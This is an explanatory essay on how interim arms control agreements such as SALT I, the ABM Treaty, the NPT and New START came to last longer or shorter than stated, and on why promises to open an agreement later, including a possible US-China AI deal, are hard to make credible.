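# When interim arms control agreements become permanent, and how temporariness can be made credible

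## What makes an arms control agreement temporary

In an arms control agreement, states accept limits on weapons they could otherwise build, keep or use. Some agreements have an end date, and a few are titled "interim" because the parties intend to replace them with a fuller agreement. The end date is a poor guide to how long an agreement lasts. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze parts of their missile forces for five years, but they observed the freeze for about fourteen. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states renounce nuclear weapons while five keep them, took effect in 1970 for twenty-five years, and in 1995 its parties made it permanent.

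The consequences of such delay differ between states. Some states, here called the leaders, make and control the agreement, while outsiders are affected by it but do not control it. When the promised date arrives, someone usually gains from letting it pass. Who gains, and what others can do about it, depends considerably on a few often overlooked treaty clauses.

### The clauses that govern time

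Negotiators settle most questions of timing in a treaty's final clauses. The term starts at entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) on 26 May 1972, but it took effect only on 3 October, when the two sides exchanged notices of acceptance. Their delegations had agreed that neither side would do anything in the meantime that the text would forbid. The NPT required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states before it could take effect, so its twenty-five years ran from March 1970 rather than from its signing in July 1968.

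The duration clause sets how long an agreement lasts and how it ends. Finite terms are common in treaties generally. *Terminating Treaties* (2012), by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, cites a study of 146 treaties drawn at random from the United Nations' published series, two-thirds of which had a finite duration. In arms control, however, Thomas Graham's 1989 article *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* described unlimited duration as the standard clause, giving the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water as an example. An end date in an arms control treaty is therefore a departure from the norm that some negotiator wanted.

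Setting a date also differs from promising a successor agreement. Diplomats call a stopgap a *modus vivendi*, which the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines as a provisional agreement that its makers intend to replace with a more permanent and detailed one. Such arrangements are usually informal. The Interim Agreement was more formal but followed the same idea. It was to last five years "unless replaced earlier", and the parties undertook to keep negotiating. The NPT had a date, but its parties never described it as a stopgap.

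Some treaties allow extension. The UN handbook on final clauses gives the example of the Food Aid Convention of 1999, which was due to end in June 2002. Its members extended it by one year and then by two more. Other treaties limit how long they can be extended. New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear arms, had a ten-year term and, as Helfer records, allowed an extension of no more than five years. Once the two governments had used those five years, the treaty had no clause that let them extend it further.

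Withdrawal on notice lets one state leave early. Arms control agreements usually permit it when a state decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Interim Agreement required six months' notice, and the NPT requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. Helfer observes that arms control treaties are unusual in requiring a state to give reasons, but the departing state generally judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough. Withdrawal ends a two-party treaty, while a treaty with many members stays in force for the remaining members. Withdrawals are infrequent. Of 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, 191 had lost a member in this way.

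At a review, the parties to a treaty judge how it is working, but their obligations stay the same. An amendment changes those obligations, so it matters who can block one. Under Article VIII of the NPT, in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The decision on how long to extend the treaty after its first twenty-five years needed only a majority of the parties, with no vetoes. The other parties could therefore outvote the nuclear-weapon states and board members on the treaty's duration but not on its contents.

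### Stated and actual duration

The clearest case of a "permanent" treaty that ended is the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement. Each side gave up defending its whole territory against missiles and kept at most two small defended areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. The reasoning was that a state has less need to build up missiles when its opponent has no nationwide defence to overwhelm. Article XV first makes the treaty "of unlimited duration", but its next paragraph contains the right to withdraw on six months' notice.

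The ABM Treaty was permanent, but on 9 May 1972 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Soviet delegation that the United States could have grounds to leave it if the two sides failed to reach a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years. The five years ran out in October 1977 with no such agreement, and the United States stayed in the treaty. That autumn the two governments held their first five-year review and agreed that the treaty needed no amendment.

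The United States eventually withdrew from the ABM Treaty for other reasons. President George W. Bush announced the decision on 13 December 2001, and the State Department sent diplomatic notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints. The notes said that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and that other states and armed groups were acquiring weapons of mass destruction, with some of them developing long-range missiles. Much of this had built up over a decade, and a strict reader might doubt that it amounted to "extraordinary events", but nobody outside Washington had the power to decide whether it did. Vladimir Putin called the decision "mistaken" but added that it did not threaten Russia, as Boese reported in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*. The withdrawal took effect on 13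 June 2002, and Bush (2002) asked Congress for the full missile-defence budget that day in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

"Unlimited", then, means only that no date will end the treaty by itself. The gap between what the parties wrote and what they did runs in both directions:

| Agreement | Stated duration | What happened | Time in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
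| SALT I Interim Agreement | Five years from October 1972 | Both sides went on observing it after it expired | About 14 years |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited, from October 1972 | The United States withdrew in June 2002 | Just under 30 years |
| NPT | 25 years from March 1970, then a decision | The parties made it indefinite in May 1995 | Still in force |
| New START | Ten years from February 2011, plus five at most | The parties used the extension, then it expired in February 2026 | 15 years |

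### Five ways an interim agreement can finish

An interim agreement is meant to end when another replaces it. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules, a treaty terminates when all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and mean the later one to govern. The parties to the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 listed the earlier drug treaties, back to the opium convention of 1912, and ended them among themselves. If a party to an old treaty stays out of the new one, the old treaty still governs its relations with the states that joined.

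An agreement can also lapse, expiring with nothing to replace it, as New START did on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and that Washington had wanted a better deal that included China (Коммерсантъ, 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). This account largely reflects the Russian side. In late September the United States and Russia still had no nuclear arms control treaty, and the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

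In an informal continuation, the agreement expires but the parties keep following it. This resembles an extension but has much less legal force. In September 1977, days before the Interim Agreement expired, Washington and then Moscow announced that they would keep to it. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, describes the American announcement as conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. After expiry, neither government owed the other the six months' notice of withdrawal that the agreement had required.

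The parties can decide to make the agreement permanent instead of letting it expire, as the members of the NPT did. One party can also break it off before the expiry date, either lawfully by giving notice or by violating the terms. A serious violation of a two-party treaty entitles the other side to suspend or end it.

### When the parties agree on nothing

Several of these endings need a decision, and states often fail to reach one. The default rule determines what happens then. Suppose two states, North and South, freeze their missiles for five years, North at 1,000 and South at 600, and promise to meet in the fifth year to settle what comes next. They meet but agree on nothing. If the freeze ends unless both vote to renew it, South may now build, and North has to offer South something to keep its lead. If the freeze continues until both vote to change it, North can keep its lead by rejecting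 every proposal, and South has to offer something to win North's vote.

Automatic expiry can weaken the bargaining position of the state that is behind. If North could build three missiles for every one South built, South would fear the end of a freeze more than North would, so automatic expiry would give North more leverage. A default rule favours the side that would mind its outcome less, and which side that is can change between signing and the expiry date.

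Treaties sometimes fail to specify what happens if the parties cannot agree on an extension. The NPT's parties were to hold a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods, but the text does not say what would happen if the conference decided nothing. In 1988 India, which was not a party, and Nigeria, which was, both spoke at the United Nations of the treaty expiring in 1995. Graham, then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that it could not. He argued that the conference could choose only how the treaty would continue, so a deadlock or boycott would leave it in force until a majority agreed otherwise. He wrote in a personal capacity, though his government had an obvious interest in that reading. His argument from the wording is a good one, but the text does not settle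 the question. On the Indian and Nigerian reading, states unhappy with the treaty could have ended it by refusing to agree to anything. The conference reached a decision in 1995, so neither reading was tested.

### Ending and opening

Whether an arms control agreement ends is a separate question from whether it opens to other countries, though people who worry that a temporary deal will become permanent often confuse the two. The end of New START only released the two largest nuclear powers from their limits, and gave no other country a seat, a vote or a benefit. The ABM Treaty was formally permanent but closed to other countries, and its two members also agreed not to transfer to others the systems it limited. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 is also of unlimited duration, but any state may join it, and every member accepts the same ban.

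An agreement can also be "open" in the sense of offering outsiders a share of the benefits, a part in verification, a vote, or the right to develop the technology, and it may offer some of these without the others. The NPT is open to every state for signature. Its members without nuclear weapons have a right to take part in exchanges of peaceful nuclear technology, and each had a vote on the treaty's extension in 1995. Their part in verification is to be inspected, since only they must accept the safeguards in Article III. They may not develop nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and changing that date would need the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

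Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that has not consented to it, so outside states ordinarily cannot insist that a deal between two others end or widen on time. But the convention allows the parties to choose to grant outside states rights, and to make those rights irrevocable without their agreement.

An agreement on AI between the United States and China could have a firm end date, expire on schedule, and still leave every other country as excluded as before, with the two rivals no longer restrained. If the two intend to let other countries in, they need a separate clause that sets what those countries will receive and when, and a default rule for when the two cannot agree.

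## Why a promise to share power later is hard to believe

A clause that lets other countries in later is a promise by the leading countries to give up an advantage. The outsiders must decide whether to believe it at the signing, years before anyone can check. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. This can happen even if the leading countries are sincere when they sign and both sides prefer the bargain to having none.

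### Promises that nobody can enforce

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) treated the right to be sued as a legal privilege, because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. He also imagined a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go but fears being reported. The prisoner would gladly promise to stay silent, but once free would have no reason to keep the promise. About the best Schelling could suggest was that the prisoner commit some disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, which the kidnapper could then use for blackmail. Powerful states are often in the prisoner's position, because no court can reliably hold them to their word.

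Governments also have this trouble with their own later decisions. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) calls a policy consistent if it is the best choice at every date, given what has already happened and that policymakers will keep choosing in the same way. Such a policy often produces worse results than a fixed rule. Patents are one of the paper's examples. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the country does best if everyone may copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the time would cancel the patent. Inventors would expect this and invent less.

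The problem arises even when policymakers are far-sighted, as Kydland and Prescott stress. Their policymaker considers how each decision affects the whole future, but nothing makes later policymakers care about the expectations on which people acted earlier. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even without conflicting interests, in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

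Outsiders to an interim agreement are in much the same position as the inventor. They must first accept limits or do without a rival programme, while the leaders are due to share power later. By then the leaders already have what they made the promise to get.

### Bargains undone by shifting power

The political scientist James Fearon brought the problem into the study of war. War is costly, so there is always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that they hide their strength and resolve from each other. The other is that they may be unable to commit to the deal, even when each understands the other's motives perfectly.

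In his model, state A will be stronger next year than it is now, and state B can attack before that happens. A would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, but B knows that next year A will do best by demanding as much as B will accept. B therefore attacks now if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the cost of war to B, and δ is the discount factor, the present value of one unit received a year from now. Roughly, B attacks if it expects its chances of winning to fall by a lot relative to the cost of war. B does this even though it doesn't expect A to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

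Sometimes the concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wanted to avoid.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism underlies several models of this kind, including models of civil war and coups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are dividing something worth 10 a year, or 100 in all at a discount factor of 0.9. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 60 and the rising state 20, and the war destroys the other 20. If they fight next year, the rising state can expect 80, so it can't credibly promise to give up more than 20 from then on,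 which is worth 18 today. Even if it also offers all 10 of this year's benefits, the total is only 28. The declining state can get 60 by fighting now, so it fights, although peace would have saved the two of them 20.

Powell's general condition is δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]. B is the total value to be divided, and M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states can each secure by force. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states gain by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 52 and the surplus is 20.

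When power shifts quickly, the declining side has reason to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk that one will strike before a rival builds it.

Powell describes another model of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over territory and each concession strengthens the state that receives it. If small concessions shift power only slightly, the states never fight. The weaker state keeps conceding because, at each step, fighting would leave it no better off. Outsiders who lose leverage gradually may likewise find that no single delay is worth a confrontation, and the agreement could then become permanent without a crisis.

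### Why elites gave votes instead of promises

A ruling elite that promises reform has the same problem at home. In the nineteenth century most Western elites gave poorer people the vote, although poorer voters were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) explains this as a way to make a promise of redistribution credible. In its model, the poor majority can threaten revolution only in some years. In a dangerous year the elite can calm the poor by taxing itself and handing out the money, but it stops when the danger passes. If dangerous years are rare, the poor know that the payments will soon end and revolt anyway. The elite can prevent this only by extending the vote, because a poor majority will then set the taxes in quiet years as well.

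In the model, frequent threats make the elite less likely to extend the vote, because an elite that expects another threat soon has a reason to keep redistributing income. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state while a Prussian oligarchy kept control of the government.

Their British evidence is fairly direct. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced reform in 1831, he told parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", he said. The Reform Act of 1832 opened the system only slightly. Afterwards the electorate numbered 813,000, and about 23 million people still had no vote.

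Historians have also suggested that the elite's values changed, that rival factions wanted new supporters, or that the middle class drove reform. Acemoglu and Robinson grant that each probably played some part. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to the article. For treaties, the mechanism matters more than the exact point at which payments stop being enough. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the economics prize, cited this line of work for explaining why institutions persist and change.

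The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. In France, the provisional government introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. Giving outsiders a say in later decisions is firmer than a promise of future benefits, but it can still be reversed.

### The argument step by step

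Applied to an interim agreement, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The leaders gain more by keeping the arrangement closed than by opening it, as long as nobody punishes them.
2. Outsiders can punish them for staying closed, but the power to do so shrinks while the outsiders wait.
3. No court or stronger state can force the leaders to open.
4. On the promised date, the leaders will weigh the gain from staying closed against the punishment that the outsiders can still impose.
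5. If the date is far enough away, the gain will be larger, and the leaders will stay closed.
6. The outsiders can foresee this at the signing, so they should not believe the promise.

This problem arises even if the leaders were sincere when they signed. On the agreed date, their government will face the same choice as one that never meant to keep its promise, and different people may be making that choice.

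The argument depends mainly on the claim that outsiders lose power over time, which could be false in a given case. One reason to expect this loss is that leaders want outsiders' signatures most before the outsiders sign. A capability that the leaders keep to themselves may also make them less dependent on everyone else, and outsiders who have given up their own programmes need time to restart them. But some outsiders grow stronger while they wait, and the argument does not apply to them.

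### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Staying closed is worth 10 a year to the leaders, which at a discount factor of 0.9 is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100, if it lasts forever. If the leaders refuse to open, the outsiders can impose a single penalty, for example by cutting off trade or withdrawing from the agreement together. The leaders would lose 150 if the penalty were imposed today, and that loss shrinks by 20% a year.

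Today the penalty of 150 exceeds the gain of 100, so the leaders would open if the outsiders insisted. They would still open after one year, when the penalty is 120, but not after two years, when it is 96. The penalty equals the gain when 150 × 0.8ᵗ = 100, which gives t ≈ 1.8 years. A promise to open is therefore believable within that time but not in five years.

If the yearly gain also grows, the date comes sooner. The table compares the penalty with the value of staying closed from each date onward.

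| Years after signing | Penalty | Staying closed, constant gain | Staying closed, gain grows 2% a year | Staying closed, gain grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 122 | 182 |
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 124 | 191 |
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 127 | 200 |
| 3 | 77 | 100 | 129 | 210 |

With 2% annual growth, the latest believable date is about ten months away. With 5% growth, no date is believable, because the gain is larger than the penalty from the start. This is the case whenever growth is above about 3.7%. Small differences in growth matter so much because the leaders expect to receive the gain indefinitely but suffer the penalty only once.

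Patience makes the promise less believable here, although patient parties usually cooperate more easily in repeated dealings because they value the future. Leaders with a discount factor of 0.95 value staying closed at 200 and would never open, while leaders with a factor of 0.8 value it at 50, and their promise to open within about 4.9 years would be believable.

Two simplifications affect this result in opposite ways. The first is that the leaders either open completely or stay closed. In practice they could open partway, and after three years the outsiders could still hold out for concessions that leave the leaders up to 77 worse off. The leaders would probably offer some benefits and keep the vote to themselves. The second is that the outsiders are certain to impose the penalty. But punishing the leaders would also hurt the outsiders, and Schelling points out that once a threat has failed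 to deter, its maker has no reason left to carry it out. If the leaders expect the outsiders to hold back, the latest believable date is earlier than 1.8 years. Anything that stops the penalty from shrinking, such as a hostage handed over at the signing, would make that date later.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control atomic energy from the raw materials onward, owning or managing every dangerous activity and licensing and inspecting the rest. Once adequate controls were working and punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and tell the authority how to make them. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb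 banned first and the controls set up afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary and notes that it failed.

The text of the speech, in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), shows why the order mattered. The authority's earliest tasks were to include surveying the world's uranium and thorium and taking control of them. Other countries would therefore have had to admit inspectors and give up control of their ores while the United States still had its bombs. The United States would have had to carry out its side of the bargain only when controls were "adequate" and "fully effective". Baruch gave no date for this and did not explain who would judge. He did want the charter to fix the stages, which would have left less room for excuses.

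Baruch, on the American side, had the same fear. He argued that nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, and that a country would need "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only twelve months if it seized one of the authority's plants. He therefore insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Each government wanted the other to go first in taking a step that would be hard to undo.

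The episode supports only part of the argument. Both governments could see that the other might have a motive to cheat once it had received its share, which is Fearon's point. But while the Soviet Union waited, it was reducing the American advantage rather than losing leverage, because it was developing its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. Countries with no prospect of a bomb were much more like the outsiders in the numerical illustration.

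The plan may also have failed because Soviet leaders did not want an agreement. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paying close attention to their position at the UN without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they did not want an agreement on any terms, solving the commitment problem would not have produced one. The dispute over who should go first was real, but it may not have decided the outcome.

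### Reputation, domestic pressure and legitimacy

Leaders who break a promise may find that nobody trusts the next one. Schelling thought many agreements hold because the future dealings a cheat would lose are worth more than the gain from cheating. In the illustration, if leaders who break the promise also lose 30 in trust, whatever the date, the latest believable date moves from 1.8 years to about 3.4. Reputation can solve the problem completely only if the loss is large. If it is more than 100, the leaders will keep the promise at any date.

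Concern for reputation may not be enough to make the promise credible. Fearon argues that reputation matters only when states expect to meet again in sufficiently similar circumstances, and a deal on a decisive technology might happen only once. Schelling adds that people can stake their reputations only on something observers can check, but leaders can nearly always say that the conditions for sharing power are not yet met. In a deal between two powers, each most needs a good reputation with the other, and since both gain from the delay, neither has much reason to hold it against the other.

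Domestic politics can also make a government keep its promise. Fearon notes that leaders sometimes make an announcement credible by ensuring that they would suffer politically if it proved false. This could work if a large domestic group, perhaps exporters or scientists, wanted the arrangement opened. But most voters in a leading country share in the advantage that opening would give away, and outsiders cannot vote there. In Schelling's examples, negotiators stir up public opinion at home so that they cannot make concessions. A legislature can also prevent concessions, and even Baruch's offer was subject to American constitutional processes.

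The most serious difficulty for the argument is that leaders need legitimacy. Rules that outsiders regard as unfair are hard to run, because leaders need outsiders to admit inspectors, police exports and report violations. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, ask why the British elite allowed democratization when it held power. If the elite stood to gain from a wider electorate, it did not have to be threatened into accepting one. Leaders who depend on willing cooperation might likewise gain from sharing power, and the premise that they do better by keeping it to themselves would then be false.

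How much power outsiders lose over time depends on whether the leaders need their cooperation every year or only at the beginning. If the leaders need it every year, outsiders can withhold it every year, and their power to punish does not shrink. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, when the poor can often threaten revolt, the elite keeps giving them money but does not give them the vote. Outsiders in a similar position can expect continued benefits, but they could receive technology, aid and regular consultation for decades and still have no say in the rules.

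## How the five-year SALT I agreement lasted fourteen years

The SALT I Interim Agreement had only two parties, and either could have gone back to building missiles the day it expired. Outside states that have given up their own programmes usually have no such option. In 1972 the State Department described the agreement to President Nixon as "limited in scope and time", and a commentary posted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it a "holding action". Yet both governments kept to it for almost nine years after it expired, with no agreement on strategic offensive arms legally in force between them.

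### What the two sides froze

Under Article I of the *Interim Agreement*, neither side could start building fixed launchers, usually underground silos, for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Each side could finish the silos already under construction, and the text includes no figure for either side. Article II barred them from converting silos for light or older missiles into silos for heavy ones. American negotiators worried most about the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile.

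The parties did set numbers for submarines, in a protocol. The United States had 656 launchers on submarines and could go up to 710, on no more than 44 modern boats. The Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950, on no more than 62 boats. To go above the lower figure, a side had to dismantle one old launcher for each new one, so its overall total stayed the same.

The totals were unequal. Senators and officials went through them in closed hearings in November 1977, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

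| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,600 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Total launchers | 1,710 | 2,347 |

Each side used its own satellites and other "national technical means", rather than inspectors, to check the other, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it.

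Besides the five-year term in Article VIII and the promise to keep negotiating, the agreement had one more safeguard against a lasting inequality. In Article VII, the parties agreed that the freeze would not prejudice the scope or terms of any later limits, so on paper neither could cite the 1972 numbers as a precedent. Article XI of the ABM Treaty, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, also requires the parties to keep negotiating on offensive arms. This duty is weak because a government can fulfill it for years just by attending talks.

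### What they left free

The agreement limited launchers but put few limits on the missiles inside them. Article IV permitted modernization and replacement. Neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent, but within that limit each could install better missiles. The most important improvement was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets. The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs by 1972. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* points out that the United States also had more warheads than the Soviet Union, and concludes that the agreement was not significant as an arms control measure.

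That verdict is a little harsh, but the omissions explain why Washington could accept fewer launchers. Paul Warnke, who led the American negotiators under President Carter, told the senators that the freeze had excluded bombers and that the American lead in warheads had been very substantial. When Senator Clifford Case recalled officials saying in 1972 that the limits matched what the United States had planned to build anyway, Warnke agreed.

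The advantage did not last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side has 1,000 launchers with three warheads each and the other has 1,600 with one each. The first side leads by 3,000 warheads to 1,600. If the second side then puts three warheads on each of its missiles, it has 4,800, and its lead in launchers, which nobody minded at the signing, becomes the main problem. Something like this happened after 1972. In September 1977, according to the Soviet minutes of their talk, Carter told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the speed at which the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on its heavy missiles was unexpected and troubling (*Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter*, University of Maryland, 1977). After five years of delay, the lack of limits on MIRVs, which had suited the Americans in 1972, worried them.

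Mobile missiles were another gap in the agreement. The Soviet delegation argued that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply to them. The Americans wanted a ban because mobile launchers are hard to count, but they dropped the demand to get the agreement signed. Instead, they declared unilaterally that they would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The two sides also could not agree on a definition of a heavy missile, so the American delegation read out its own. The Soviet Union later replaced some of its light SS-11 missiles with the considerably larger SS-19. Warnke thought such statements were worthless. The Soviet Union had refused to promise what the Americans said they expected, so nobody could accuse it of breaking a promise.

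### The threat to leave the ABM Treaty

The American delegation's one device for making the freeze temporary was Gerard Smith's warning on 9 May 1972 that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty. Smith said that without a fuller agreement within five years, American supreme interests "could be jeopardized", using the language of the treaty's withdrawal clause. He added that the United States did not want this to happen and that the administration would tell Congress about the statement.

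The ABM Treaty was meant to give Soviet leaders a reason to negotiate on offensive missiles. Both governments valued the treaty, and if Soviet leaders stalled, they would risk losing its limits on American defences. The statement on the treaty concerned what the United States itself might do, so unlike the statement on mobile missiles, it did not depend on Soviet consent.

The deadline passed without an agreement, and on 21 November 1977 the Standing Consultative Commission (1977), where the two governments discussed compliance, reported on the treaty's first review. The two sides agreed that the treaty was operating effectively, served the security of both, and "facilitates progress" towards limits on offensive arms. Smith had warned that a lack of such progress might end the treaty, but the United States was now praising the treaty for helping to bring that progress about.

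The communiqué contains no explanation for the change, so the reasons can only be inferred. The United States seems to have dropped the threat before the deadline. In August 1977, Carter's written guidance for the talks postponed deciding the scope and timing of the ABM review until after the next meeting with Gromyko, and it contained nothing about leaving the treaty.

Withdrawal would also have hurt the United States. It had closed its only missile-defence site in 1976 and had no new system ready, while the Soviet Union would have been free to build defences against American missiles. Officials also believed a fuller agreement was near. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the senators on 3 November that its outlines were in sight, and later that month Senator Frank Church mentioned reports that the two sides might finish within weeks. Leaving the ABM Treaty then would have wrecked the talks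 that the threat of withdrawal was meant to speed up.

Washington also could not easily blame Moscow alone for the delay, since Carter had reopened the terms earlier that year. Smith's warning left room not to act, because he had said only that interests "could" be jeopardized. Even without these reasons, the drawbacks of withdrawal and the hope of an early agreement would probably have kept the United States from withdrawing. Schelling's difficulty with threats applies here, since carrying this one out in October 1977 would have hurt the United States and gained it nothing.

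### Jackson's amendment and the search for equal numbers

Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution instead of submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. When he signed the resolution, he called the process "a cooperative venture" (Nixon 1972, *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*). The resolution became Public Law 92-448, reprinted in an international law journal as *United States* (1973).

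Congress attached an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The request was not binding, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president who ignored it could expect to lose the vote. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's volume of SALT II documents describes Jackson as a "constant thorn" in the side of the White House and the State Department. Article VII had left the terms of a later agreement open, and Jackson specified one that it had to include.

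Negotiators met his demand in outline within about two years. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Warnke regarded this as a breakthrough because the Soviet Union had accepted equal totals for the first time. The new agreement was to take over when the freeze expired in October 1977 and run until the end of 1985. In their joint statement (Atomic Archive, *Vladivostok Agreement*, 1974), the two leaders described a long-term agreement as a significant contribution to reducing the danger of war.

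If the United States and the Soviet Union had turned what they had agreed into a treaty by 1977, the Interim Agreement would have ended as planned. But they disagreed over the American cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that can carry a nuclear warhead, and over the Soviet Backfire bomber, which the Americans feared could reach their territory. An American draft from the Ford years, the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, would have left out both weapons for the time being and aimed at a further agreement before 3 October 1977. The two sides did not settle on that basis.

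Carter then sought a more ambitious agreement. In March 1977 Vance took a proposal to Moscow for deep cuts and limits on improving missiles, with a fallback close to the Vladivostok terms that postponed the hard questions. The Soviet Union rejected both as inconsistent with Vladivostok, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By May the two sides had a framework for talks, but American officials were warning that they might not finish by October. A newspaper report from that month, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, already predicted that the two countries would extend the deadline.

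Jackson's amendment may have lengthened the talks. A fair comparison of totals had to include bombers, which the 1972 agreement had left out, and counting bombers made the cruise missiles they carried an issue too. Gromyko told Carter that aviation was the component the new agreement had added. The amendment stopped the unequal freeze from becoming the permanent settlement, but it probably also helped to prolong the freeze.

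### October 1977

The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records how Carter's advisers discussed the approaching expiry date in early July. Vance preferred not to seek an extension yet, from either Congress or the Soviet Union, because he did not want Congress to debate the Interim Agreement, and with it SALT as a whole, at that moment. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wondered whether it would be better to raise the matter with Moscow early, because the Soviet Union might otherwise use the deadline to apply pressure in September. His deputy, David Aaron, feared that the Soviet side might simply refuse. Vance had already said in public that the administration could either extend the agreement or let it lapse. The group decided to do nothing for the time being.

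By late August they had found a form that avoided both risks. In *Memorandum From President Carter to Vice President Mondale, Secretary of State Vance*, also addressed to the defence secretary, Harold Brown, the president instructed his officials to propose "parallel, unilateral statements". Each side would announce that it would do nothing inconsistent with the Interim Agreement as long as the other side did the same and talks on SALT II continued. He also told officials to consult Congress when it returned. The two governments issued their statements in late September.

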